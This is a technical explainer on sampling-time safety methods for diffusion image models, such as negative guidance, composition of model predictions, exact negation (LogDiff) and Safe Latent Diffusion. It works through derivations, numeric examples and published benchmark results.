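# Enforcing safety by combining diffusion models at sampling time

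## How diffusion models generate, and where a safeguard can act

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into data, most often an image, through a series of small denoising steps. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image all work this way or in a closely related one. Because the image forms gradually, software can intervene before it is finished. At each step, it can mix the model's prediction with a second one, from another model or from the same model under a different prompt, to push the image towards or away from some content. This mixing is called composition. Safety researchers use it to steer outputs away from nudity, violence, copyrighted pictures or the faces of private people without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network).

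### From noise to image

Training starts at the clean end. The training code takes an image $x_0$ from the dataset, picks a timestep $t$ at random, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and blends the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

A fixed schedule sets $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ so that $x_t$ is nearly all noise at one end of the sequence and nearly all image at the other. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input, along with a caption if it needs to follow prompts, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error between the predicted and true noise.

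Generation runs in reverse. The sampler, the code that calls the network, starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because a very noisy state is compatible with many images and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average. Each step rules out some of these images, so the average becomes sharper. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used 250 steps when comparing network designs, but found that as few as 25 could match the leading earlier generator on the ImageNet photo collection.

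A noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ also contains an estimate of the finished image, which simple algebra recovers:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

And it contains the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy state. The score is the direction in which a small change to $x_t$ would raise its probability fastest:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma_t}$$

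*Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains the minus sign this way: noise corrupted a natural image, so moving against the noise leads back towards natural images. Take a single pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), at a timestep where $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$. If its noisy value is 0.2 and the network estimates the noise at 0.5, the clean estimate is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.8 = −0.125 and the score is about −0.83. The noise estimate, the clean estimate and the score all express the same information. "Denoiser" can therefore mean a network that outputs any of them, and methods in different safety papers often use the same arithmetic even when their formulas look different.

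Many current models use a close variant, flow matching. It blends image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, which points from image to noise. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives this recipe with the direction of $t$ reversed. The clean estimate again follows by algebra, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t v$, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses it to see, partway through a run, what image the model is heading towards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that noise, clean-image, score and velocity predictions all convert into one another, and that every such blending path is a rescaled and retimed version of the straight one. A safeguard designed for an older model should therefore carry over in principle,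 although a weight tuned to one schedule may not suit another.

### Guidance, and guidance in reverse

Guidance strengthens the pull of a prompt or a class label, and its formula is the one that most sampler safeguards modify. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a condition $c$, such as the label "dog",

$$p(x_t \mid c) = \frac{p(x_t)\, p(c \mid x_t)}{p(c)}$$

Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(c)$ does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

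$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

On the right, the first term is the ordinary score, which the diffusion model supplies. The second is the gradient of a classifier: how to alter the noisy image so that the classifier becomes more confident of seeing a dog. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images for this purpose and multiplied its term by a guidance weight, here $\omega$:

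$$\nabla \log p(x_t) + \omega\, \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t)$$

This is classifier guidance. At $\omega = 1$ it is Bayes' rule; above 1 it exaggerates the condition.

Classifier guidance requires training a special classifier, because ordinary ones have not been trained on partly noised images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also noted that following a classifier's gradient closely resembles an adversarial attack on it, so the images might score well on classifier-based measures simply by fooling the classifiers. The same concern applies to a safeguard that steers generation with one detector of unsafe images and is evaluated with a similar one.

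Their alternative removes the classifier. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives $\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$, and a diffusion model can supply both terms on the right if it can run with the condition and without it. Put that into the guidance formula, convert scores to noise estimates, and the result is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

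Here $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. One network learns to make both the conditional and unconditional predictions because the training code blanks out the condition at random. Ho and Salimans found that doing this for 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and better than 50%. They write the weight as $w = \omega - 1$, which often causes confusion when comparing settings across papers. Each sampling step requires two network calls.

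Return to the pixel with noisy value 0.2. Suppose the network estimates its noise at 0.5 with an empty prompt and 0.3 with the user's prompt. The prompt's contribution is the difference, −0.2, and the weight multiplies it:

| Guidance weight $\omega$ | Combined noise estimate | Implied clean pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.475 |
| 8 | −1.1 | 1.075 |

At a weight of 8, the pixel's value is outside the valid range. Real images show a milder form of this. Ho and Salimans note that their strongly guided samples have saturated colours.

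A negative prompt is a second text, $c_-$, that describes what the user does not want. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, give the formula in terms of clean-image estimates; in terms of noise it reads

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_+) - \epsilon(x_t, c_-)]$$

where $c_+$ is the ordinary prompt. With an empty $c_-$ it is classifier-free guidance again. (Many image tools save a network call by putting the negative prompt's estimate in both places where the empty one would go.) Say the negative prompt yields a noise estimate of 0.4 for the pixel. At a weight of 4 the combined estimate becomes 0.5 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.1, and the clean pixel falls from 0.475 to 0.175. Half of what the prompt was adding also belonged to the unwanted text, and the subtraction cancelled that half. Had the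 two texts produced the same estimate, nothing of the prompt would have remained.

This subtraction is called negative guidance, and the Composable Diffusion method treats it as a logical NOT. Ho and Salimans's formula already subtracts the score for the empty prompt, and they wrote that negative score terms might have other uses.

Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024), in *SafeCFG*, point out that the plain version subtracts with the same weight whatever the user asks for, so it also damages images that would have been harmless anyway. Much of the later work is about choosing a better weight.

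Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling does not in general draw from the distribution that the guidance formula describes, even with perfect scores and infinitely fine steps. The formula multiplies the probability of each image by a power of the classifier's probability, but the guided update does not carry the reweighted distribution at one noise level to the reweighted distribution at the next. Steering by such a formula is therefore a heuristic. Negative guidance does not guarantee that unsafe images become rarer by a known factor, so how often they still appear has to be measured.

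### Four places for a safeguard

The sampler is one of four places where a developer can add a safeguard. The earliest is the training data. The model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, an open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs, says that the pre-training data was filtered for several categories of "not safe for work" content and for known child sexual abuse material. By contrast, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a web collection of more than 2.32 billion English image–text pairs and kept the images that the collection's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. Filtering is slow, and correcting for anything the filter misses requires another training run.

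A safeguard can also act on the model's weights. A developer can fine-tune a trained model until it no longer produces a concept, or edit the relevant parameters directly. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company's targeted post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98%. The risks it considers include sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kim and colleagues object that fine-tuning takes resources and can degrade or erase abilities unrelated to the target.

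A sampling-time safeguard avoids retraining and can vary between requests. Schramowski and colleagues propose four strength settings, arguing that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different ones. The safeguard requires extra computation at every sampling step.

The last option is a filter on the input or the output. Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that withholds images it labels unsafe, and Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* describes filters on prompts, uploads and outputs in the company's hosted service. A filter can only block or pass what it checks, so it cannot return an altered picture the way a sampler can.

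When a model's weights are open, the four places also differ in that filtering the data or editing the weights changes the file people download, while the sampler and the filters are separate code that whoever runs the model controls. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image generator on one public website, lexica.art, with examples they knew Stable Diffusion's checker would withhold, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

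### Several models or several prompts

"Combining models" can mean two things in this literature. In one, the sampler calls two or more networks with different weights, such as a base model and a version fine-tuned for safety. In the other, it calls a single network several times under different conditions, as classifier-free guidance does. Most deployed sampler safeguards use a single network, including negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion gets three estimates from Stable Diffusion, one each for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and a description of unsafe content. SafeCFG trains a small add-on to rewrite the prompt's features, but it leaves the diffusion model unchanged and queries no other diffusion model.

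A second network takes up memory, and its predictions can be meaningfully added to the first network's only if both work on the same noisy state, with the same image encoding and noise schedule. One network run under several prompts meets these requirements automatically.

The safeguard can then use only what the base model has learned. Schramowski and colleagues openly rely on Stable Diffusion's "already acquired knowledge of inappropriateness", which was extensive because its training data was unfiltered. A model trained on thoroughly filtered data would presumably have a weaker concept of nudity to subtract. A separate model or a set of example images can supply information that the base model lacks.

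### How researchers measure the results

Checking tens of thousands of generated images by hand for each variant of a method is impractical, so researchers use automatic detectors. The usual one for nudity is NudeNet, an image classifier that outputs a probability. Another classifier, Q16, covers inappropriate content more broadly. Researchers often run them on images generated from I2P, a set of prompts drawn from real users. However, a detector applies one fixed standard, while what is acceptable varies by person and setting. For example, an image suitable for an artist may be unsuitable for a four-year-old.

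Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, which are written to get past safeguards, that produce an output the detector classifies as unsafe. Kim and colleagues count an image as unsafe when NudeNet gives a nudity probability above 0.6. The rate depends heavily on the prompts, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. On a set of 1,000 prompts called MMA-Diffusion, they measured 96.2% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 88.1% with a safeguard called Safe Latent Diffusion. The same safeguard did markedly better on two other sets, of 79 and 116 prompts. With one image for each of 79 prompts, a single image changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

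A model could avoid unsafe images by producing only blank ones, so papers also report how a safeguard affects harmless images. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares generated images with real ones by passing both sets through a recognition network and measuring the distance between their features. Kim and colleagues use 10,000 of each, with everyday captions from the COCO photo collection. Lower is usually better, but FID combines the quality of single images and the variety of the whole batch into one number, and one can improve while the other worsens. In Ho and Salimans's tests on 128-pixel ImageNet images, at 256 steps, FID improved from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $\omega = 1.3$, then worsened to 21.53 at $\omega = 5$. Over the same range the Inception Score, which is higher when images are easy to recognise, rose from 82 to 421. Small differences in implementation also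 change FID, so Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed other papers' scores with their own code wherever they could.

CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and text into a shared space, and the score is the similarity between the two positions. A working safeguard should lower the score on an unsafe prompt, because the image no longer shows what the user asked for. The score is therefore informative mainly on harmless prompts. Even there, a good average over everyday captions can hide damage to harmless requests close to the forbidden concept, such as a medical drawing or a classical statue.

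## Composable Diffusion: adding and subtracting predictions

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li et al., 2022) uses the arithmetic of guidance to express logical operations, with adding predictions standing for AND and subtracting them standing for NOT. The method, Composable Diffusion, was meant to address the tendency of image models of the time to lose parts of a long prompt, not to make them safer. It splits the prompt into short phrases and, at every sampling step, runs the network once for each phrase and combines the predictions.

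The AND rule starts from the probability of an image $x$ given several concepts:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_i p(c_i \mid x)$$

Writing the right-hand side as separate factors assumes that the concepts are conditionally independent: for a given $x$, learning that one concept is present tells you nothing more about the others. The steps that gave classifier-free guidance then turn each factor into a guidance term with its own weight:

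$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \sum_i \omega_i\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_i) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)]$$

Each step costs one network call per concept, plus one for the empty prompt.

The independence assumption is nearly harmless for a clean image. The picture determines both whether it shows a beach and whether it shows a swimsuit, so anyone who has the picture learns nothing about one from the other. But the sampler works on noisy states, where the assumption can fail. A half-formed image with a pale band along the bottom might become a beach or a wheat field, and a swimsuit is more likely if it becomes a beach.

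For NOT, Liu and colleagues put the unwanted concept in the denominator:

$$p(x \mid c_+, \text{not } c_-) \propto p(x)\, \frac{p(c_+ \mid x)}{p(c_- \mid x)}$$

The same steps then lead to the negative-prompt formula in the previous section. However, the probability that a concept is absent is $1 - p(c_- \mid x)$, and this formula uses $1/p(c_- \mid x)$ instead. If one image has a 1% chance of showing the concept and another has a 0.1% chance, their probabilities of absence are nearly equal, at 99% and 99.9%, but the reciprocal is ten times larger for the second image. Subtraction therefore continues to steer sampling away from the concept even when the image almost certainly doesn't show it.

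AND outperformed earlier methods on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects, although the training labels gave the position of only one object per image. Composable Diffusion placed one object correctly in 86% of images, two in 59% and three in 31%, compared with 71%, 28% and 7% for the best earlier method. NOT was tested on an easier task, with three facial attributes (smiling, glasses and gender). Each has two values, and the network was trained on labels for both, so "not male" corresponded to something it could already generate. "Harmful" has no labelled opposite of this kind. According to the paper, a negation can be ill-defined ("not dark" might mean bright or random noise), so the method always pairs a negated concept with a positive one.

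Composition also failed when two phrases each named a different main subject, such as a bird and a flower. Composable Diffusion had only limited success in combining models trained on different datasets, which matters for any safeguard that adds a separate safety model.

### Products, mixtures and quotients

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, state what the logical operators would mean as operations on probability distributions. For two distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$:

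$$q_{\text{prod}} \propto q_1 q_2, \qquad q_{\text{mix}} = \tfrac12 q_1 + \tfrac12 q_2, \qquad q_{\text{neg}} \propto \frac{q_1}{q_2^{\alpha}}$$

The product is high only where both distributions are high, roughly like a logical AND. The mixture is high where either distribution is high, like OR. The quotient favours points that are likely under $q_1$ and unlikely under $q_2$. The strength of this preference depends on $\alpha$, which Du and colleagues set to 0.5. Logarithms turn products into sums and quotients into differences, so a sampler can add or subtract scores. A mixture also requires the models' densities, because each model's share in the combined score depends on its density at that point.

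Even for products, the sum of the scores is correct only when there is no noise. At every other step, the sampler needs the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise. Summing the networks' scores instead gives the score of the product of the already noised distributions, which is a different distribution.

Two bell curves show how much this matters. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1 and +1. Their product is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2. Use a variance-exploding schedule, which leaves the data unscaled and simply adds noise of variance $s$. The two noised curves have variance $1+s$, and their scores add up to

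$$-\frac{x+1}{1+s} - \frac{x-1}{1+s} = -\frac{2x}{1+s}$$

The noised product has variance $\tfrac12 + s$, so the correct score is $-x/(\tfrac12 + s)$. The sum equals this score at $s = 0$, but at high noise it pulls towards the centre about twice as strongly as it should, because both of its terms include the noise.

A stochastic sampler that lowers the noise variance by a small amount $ds$ moves $x$ by the score times $ds$ and adds fresh noise of variance $ds$. With the summed score, the variance $V$ of its samples obeys

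$$\frac{dV}{ds} = \frac{4V}{1+s} - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1+s}{3} + C(1+s)^4$$

The constant $C$ depends on the start and becomes negligible when the starting noise is very high. At $s = 0$ the variance is then 1/3. A deterministic sampler uses half the score and adds no noise, which gives $dx/ds = x/(1+s)$. Every sample shrinks in proportion to $1+s$, and the final variance tends to 0 as the starting noise rises. Starting from a noise variance of 9,999, with samples of variance 10,000, the variances are:

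| Noise variance $s$ | Correct | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99.5 | 33.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 0.0016 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |

These figures assume perfect scores and infinitely fine steps, so neither better training nor a slower sampler would fix them.

Composable Diffusion's AND does better than the bare sum because it subtracts the empty-prompt prediction, which avoids most of the double counting. Suppose that prediction comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, matching the mean and variance of $q_1$ and $q_2$ pooled. The target variance is now 2/3. The stochastic sampler ends at 7/12 and the deterministic one at 1/2, so the samples are still too narrow, but by a modest amount.

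Quotients can fail in a worse way, by not defining a distribution. Dividing $q_1$ by $q_2$ with $\alpha = 1$ gives a function proportional to $e^{-2x}$, which grows without limit to the left, so no constant can scale this NOT to a total probability of one. The sampler still runs. From the same starting noise, the stochastic version returns samples with a mean near −18 and a variance near 20,000, and both figures would be larger in magnitude if the starting noise had been higher. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the quotient is a proper Gaussian, but its mean is −3, two standard deviations beyond the centre of $q_1$, which was supposed to supply the content. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the mean is −19.

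The problem is worse when the harmful concept covers a narrower range of images than the model as a whole, as it usually does. If the model's distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the unwanted concept has mean 0 and variance 1/2, negative guidance with an empty positive prompt has a valid target distribution only at weights below 1. Pixel values are bounded, so they cannot grow without limit, but the guidance still pushes them towards extremes.

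### Correcting the sampler

Du and colleagues keep the summed score and change how the sampler uses it. At each noise level that score belongs to a definite distribution, the product of the two noised curves. In the example its variance is $(1+s)/2$, which ends at the right answer, 1/2. Ordinary denoising steps let the samples drift away from these distributions, so the corrected sampler gives them time to settle:

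1. Take one ordinary denoising step to reach the next noise level.
2. Hold the noise level fixed. Move the state a short way along the summed score, add a little random noise, and repeat.
3. After a set number of repeats, go on to the next level.

The middle step is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution by taking many small random moves. Programmers can approximate it by repeating an existing denoising step several times at the same noise level. Standard code clips pixel values to the valid range between steps, and the images tended to collapse into uniform textures when this clipping was left on.

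More exact versions of MCMC accept or reject each move by comparing probabilities, which an ordinary denoiser does not output. Du and colleagues therefore trained energy-based networks for these versions. Each network outputs a single number related to the log-probability, and the gradient of that number gives the score. These networks also make mixtures possible.

MCMC sampling improved some results substantially. When a classifier guided an ImageNet model towards a chosen class, plain sampling produced that class 19% of the time. An MCMC method with momentum raised this to 90% and improved FID, and the energy-based version reached 95%. On CLEVR scenes with five cubes, accuracy rose from 57% to 62% with an ordinary denoiser and to 73% with the energy-based one. In a two-dimensional test, giving the plain sampler as many steps as MCMC closed only part of the gap.

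Sampling can take five times as long, and an energy-based network doubles the memory and computation again. The method also fails when the two distributions do not overlap, as would happen with a safeguard if only harmful images could satisfy the request.

SuperDiff, which *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduces, obtains the missing densities from ordinary denoisers. It keeps a running estimate of each model's log-density at the current state. Under variance-exploding noise, a denoising step $dx$ that lowers the noise variance by $ds$ changes the estimate by

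$$d \log q = dx \cdot \nabla \log q - \tfrac12 \lVert \nabla \log q \rVert^2\, ds$$

The right-hand side uses only the step and the scores, which the sampler has already computed. The estimate is exact when the scores are perfect and the steps are infinitely small, no matter which combination of models produced the step.

For OR, SuperDiff weights each model's score by its share of the total density at the current point. The test used two models, each trained on a different five of the ten classes of small photographs in CIFAR-10. With deterministic sampling, the separate models had FIDs of 14.0 and 13.1, and SuperDiff's OR improved this to 4.4. A single model trained on all ten classes had 6.0, though it did better than SuperDiff with stochastic sampling. But picking one of the two models at random for each image scored 4.3, so for an even mixture of whole models, random choice works as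 well as SuperDiff and needs half the network calls.

For AND, SuperDiff solves a small set of linear equations at each step to find weights that make every model's log-density change by the same amount. The result should be equally likely under all the models, which differs from sampling their product. In the Gaussian example, only $x = 0$ has equal density under both curves, so the spread of the product disappears. An image could also be equally improbable under both models. On 20 pairs of concepts in Stable Diffusion, such as a sunflower and a lemon, SuperDiff scored 39.9 on an automatic question-answering test of whether the weaker of the two concepts was visible. Averaging the predictions scored 32.5, and a single joint prompt scored 27.6. SuperDiff took 209 seconds per image, down from 1,082 with the older way of computing densities, but still slow for a public image service.

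Feynman–Kac correctors are a third repair. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, run a batch of samples, called particles, with the ordinary summed score, and work out how far that sampler strays from its target at each moment. Each particle carries a weight that records the discrepancy. From time to time the sampler copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. For a product of two models, the log-weight changes by

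$$dw = \nabla \log q_1 \cdot \nabla \log q_2 \; ds$$

up to a constant that is the same for every particle. In the Gaussian example this is $(x^2 - 1)/(1+s)^2\, ds$, which favours particles far from the centre and offsets the excessive pull inwards. If the particles start with variance $(1+s)/2$, they keep to that formula at every noise level and finish at exactly 1/2.

The arithmetic adds almost no computation to a step, but running many particles adds a lot. With Stable Diffusion XL, Skreta and colleagues found that resampling left a batch of nearly identical images, so they ran 64 particles to get one image. On eight prompts that each asked for two objects in two colours, the score on a test of whether the image followed the prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.27. Shrinking the weights and resampling over only part of the run scored 0.28 and kept more variety, with about 16 distinct images from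 1,024 particles. However, a sampler with altered weights no longer has the exact guarantee. In drug design, for molecules meant to bind two proteins, the correction improved the combined binding score from 68.1 to 75.5 at one setting, while diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

None of the three papers tests a safety filter. A developer who wants a formal guarantee would still have reason to care about such corrections, because a standard like near access-freeness applies to the distribution the sampler actually draws from. Near access-freeness limits how much more a model may favour protected works than a model that never saw them.

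### When adding scores is enough

Plain score addition often works in practice, and *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions under which it is guaranteed to work. The paper defines success by which aspect of each distribution should be kept. For example, a user who combines photos of a dog with oil paintings wants the content of the first and the style of the second. For each distribution $p_i$, a function $\Pi_i$ extracts the aspect to keep. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if applying each $\Pi_i$ to samples from $\hat p$ gives the same distribution as applying it to samples from $p_i$. This definition allows results that none of the models could produce alone, such as an image with two objects from models that each draw only one. A plain product of the distributions cannot produce such results,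 because it assigns zero probability wherever any factor does.

Their condition for success, Factorized Conditionals, concerns which parts of an image each concept controls. There must be a common background distribution $p_b$ and a separate set of coordinates $M_i$ for every concept, with all these sets independent under $p_b$. Each $p_i$ must match the background everywhere except on its own $M_i$, which it fills in independently of the rest. Drawing from $p_i$ is then like taking a background image and pasting an object into one fixed place. Under this condition, they prove, an ordinary diffusion sampler with the score

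$$\nabla \log p_b + \sum_i (\nabla \log p_i - \nabla \log p_b)$$

draws exactly the desired composition. Noise does no damage here, since the models never act on the same coordinates.

The choice of background strongly affects the results. For models trained on CLEVR scenes with single objects, using an empty scene as the background let the sampler place several objects together before quality declined. Composable Diffusion instead uses the unconditional distribution as the background, and with it the same models often produced no objects at all. The unconditional background worked much better when the training scenes were cluttered, because a random cluttered scene is close to a neutral background. Photographs with many things in them may resemble this case, which would help explain why the unconditional version often succeeds.

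Most concepts don't occupy fixed pixels, so Bradley and colleagues extend the result to any smooth, invertible transformation of the image into features, where one set of features might control style and another content. The formula still defines the right distribution, even if nobody knows the transformation, but a diffusion sampler is guaranteed to sample from it only if the transformation is a rotation or reflection of the original coordinates. Although the formula defines a correct composition for every pair of colors, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones and badly with red, green, brown and grey ones. More elaborate samplers also failed on the bad pairs. Stable Diffusion XL gave strange results when two texts, such as "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse", competed for the same features.

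The theorem is about adding concepts, but its algebra also applies to subtracting them. If a harmful concept had its own coordinates, the difference between its score and the background's would be zero in all other coordinates, and subtracting that difference would leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A forbidden logo in a known corner might come close to meeting this condition, but nudity does not, because the people, skin and poses it involves also appear in many permitted images.

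### An exact "not harmful"

The correct weight for a negation follows from elementary calculus. Let $\pi$ be the probability, given the current noisy state, that the finished image will show concept $c$. The probability that it will not is $1 - \pi$, and

$$\nabla \log (1 - \pi) = -\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}\, \nabla \log \pi$$

Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, develop this into a full set of rules called LogDiff. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the difference between the predictions with and without the concept, so exact negation subtracts the same direction as a negative prompt, differing only in its weight. The weight is about 0.01 at $\pi = 0.01$, 1 at 0.5, and 99 at 0.99. This leaves a safe image almost untouched but strongly pushes one that is clearly heading towards the concept. A constant weight is too large for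 the safe image and too small for the other.

The estimate of $\pi$ can come from a classifier trained on noisy images or from the diffusion model itself. When $\pi$ is close to 1, small errors in the estimate cause large errors in the weight. If the true probability is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.99, the weight roughly doubles, from 49 to 99. Alesiani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest capping extreme values, which makes the sampler more stable but less exact in the states where the safeguard is needed most.

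LogDiff's results for NOT are mixed. On coloured handwritten digits, 96.5% of its images satisfied the negation, against 99.5% with a constant weight. On simple three-dimensional shapes, 96.4% did, against 98.7%. For a safety filter, a failure rate of 3.5% instead of 0.5% means seven times as many bad images, though the paper calls the results comparable. Adding a term that pushes away from the most likely wrong class raised LogDiff to 98.4% on the digits and 99.3% on the shapes. On photographs of faces, LogDiff did better than the constant weight, with 80% satisfying the negation against 75%, and an FID of 23.6 against 32.9. (Without any guidance the FID was 21.6.) The main advantage of the exact weight may be that it does less harm to image quality. In a drug-design test, the goal was to generate molecules that bind one protein and not another. LogDiff scored 0.26 on a combined measure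 of drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and a method with fixed weights scored zero.

A single NOT needs only accurate scores and an accurate $\pi$. Combining it with anything else again requires the concepts to be independent, this time given every noisy state. "Harmful" is usually an OR of several categories, such as nudity and violence. LogDiff's OR rules are exact if the categories are independent or never occur together, and violence and blood meet neither condition. The rules would be exact for a content policy arranged as a tree whose branches don't overlap, but real policies have overlapping categories.

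The user's prompt raises the same difficulty. "Matches the prompt AND is not harmful" is easy to compose when the prompt has nothing to do with harm. When an adversarial prompt asks for something harmful, matching it and being harmful go together, and the simple sum of the two scores is wrong just when the safeguard is needed. One way out is to apply the NOT rule to the prompted model:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \frac{\pi_c}{1 - \pi_c}\,[\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c, h) - \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c)]$$

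Here $h$ stands for "harmful" and $\pi_c$ is the probability of harm given both the noisy state and the prompt $c$. The formula does not require prompt and harm to be independent, but it does require a good prediction of what a harmful answer to this particular prompt would look like, and a fixed list of unsafe words gives only a rough one. The Safe Denoiser has its own exact formula for removing a region of unsafe images. If every image that fits the prompt is harmful, there is nothing left to sample, so the system has to refuse or draw something the user did not ask for.

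## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a list of unsafe words

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) uses a list of 20 unsafe terms, including "hate", "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons". Schramowski and colleagues chose them guided by the content policies of services such as OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. The sampler subtracts the prediction for this list, but only in parts of the image where the user's prompt seems to lead toward the same content. The original tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so their figures are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still often compare new methods with SLD, and *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) takes it as one of two safeguards to improve on.

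### Three predictions and a switch

Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_S$ be the noise estimates for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the unsafe list. At each step the sampler combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,[\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The factor $\mu$ takes a separate value for every number in the latent, the compressed encoding of the image on which Stable Diffusion works:

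$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

(The published equation has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the text beside it describes a cap, meant to prevent image artefacts.) The safety scale $s$ is in the hundreds or thousands, so $\mu$ reaches its cap almost everywhere it is active. At $s = 1000$, a difference of 0.001 is enough to reach the cap. In practice $\mu$ is an on/off switch, and the threshold $\lambda$ sets where it is on. A higher threshold removes more unsafe content but also changes more of the picture.

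For the pixel in the earlier examples, the noise estimates are 0.5 with no prompt, 0.3 with the user's prompt and 0.4 with the unsafe text. The difference $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ is −0.1, which is below any of the thresholds in use, so SLD subtracts the full unsafe direction and gets the same result as a negative prompt. If the unsafe estimate is 0.25 instead, the unsafe text lowers the estimate more than the user's prompt does, but the difference is +0.05, so SLD makes no correction with a threshold of 0.01. In the mirror-image case, with estimates of 0.7 for the prompt and 0.75 for the unsafe text, the difference is −0.05 and SLD does correct. The outcome therefore depends on the sign of a latent value, which has no fixed connection with harm.

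Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, call SLD's weight a heuristic and note that the exact formula for negation has no element-by-element weights. Such weights do allow local edits, so the sampler can put clothes on a figure without changing the landscape behind it. Adaptive methods such as *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) instead base the weight on evidence that the unwanted concept is appearing.

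Two further parameters control timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, SLD applies no correction, which lets the overall composition form undisturbed. A long warm-up restricts the safeguard to details, while a short one lets it rearrange the scene. The other addition is momentum, a running average $\nu$ of past corrections:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + m\,\nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta\,\nu_t + (1-\beta)\,\gamma_t$$

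Momentum starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up, so an image that has been developing harmful content from the start gets a stronger correction once the warm-up ends. If the plain correction stayed constant, $\gamma$ would settle at $1/(1-m)$ times that correction, which is twice as large at $m = 0.5$. Schramowski and colleagues saw serious artefacts when $m$ was above 0.5. A larger $\beta$ makes the average change more slowly.

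They published four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $m$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

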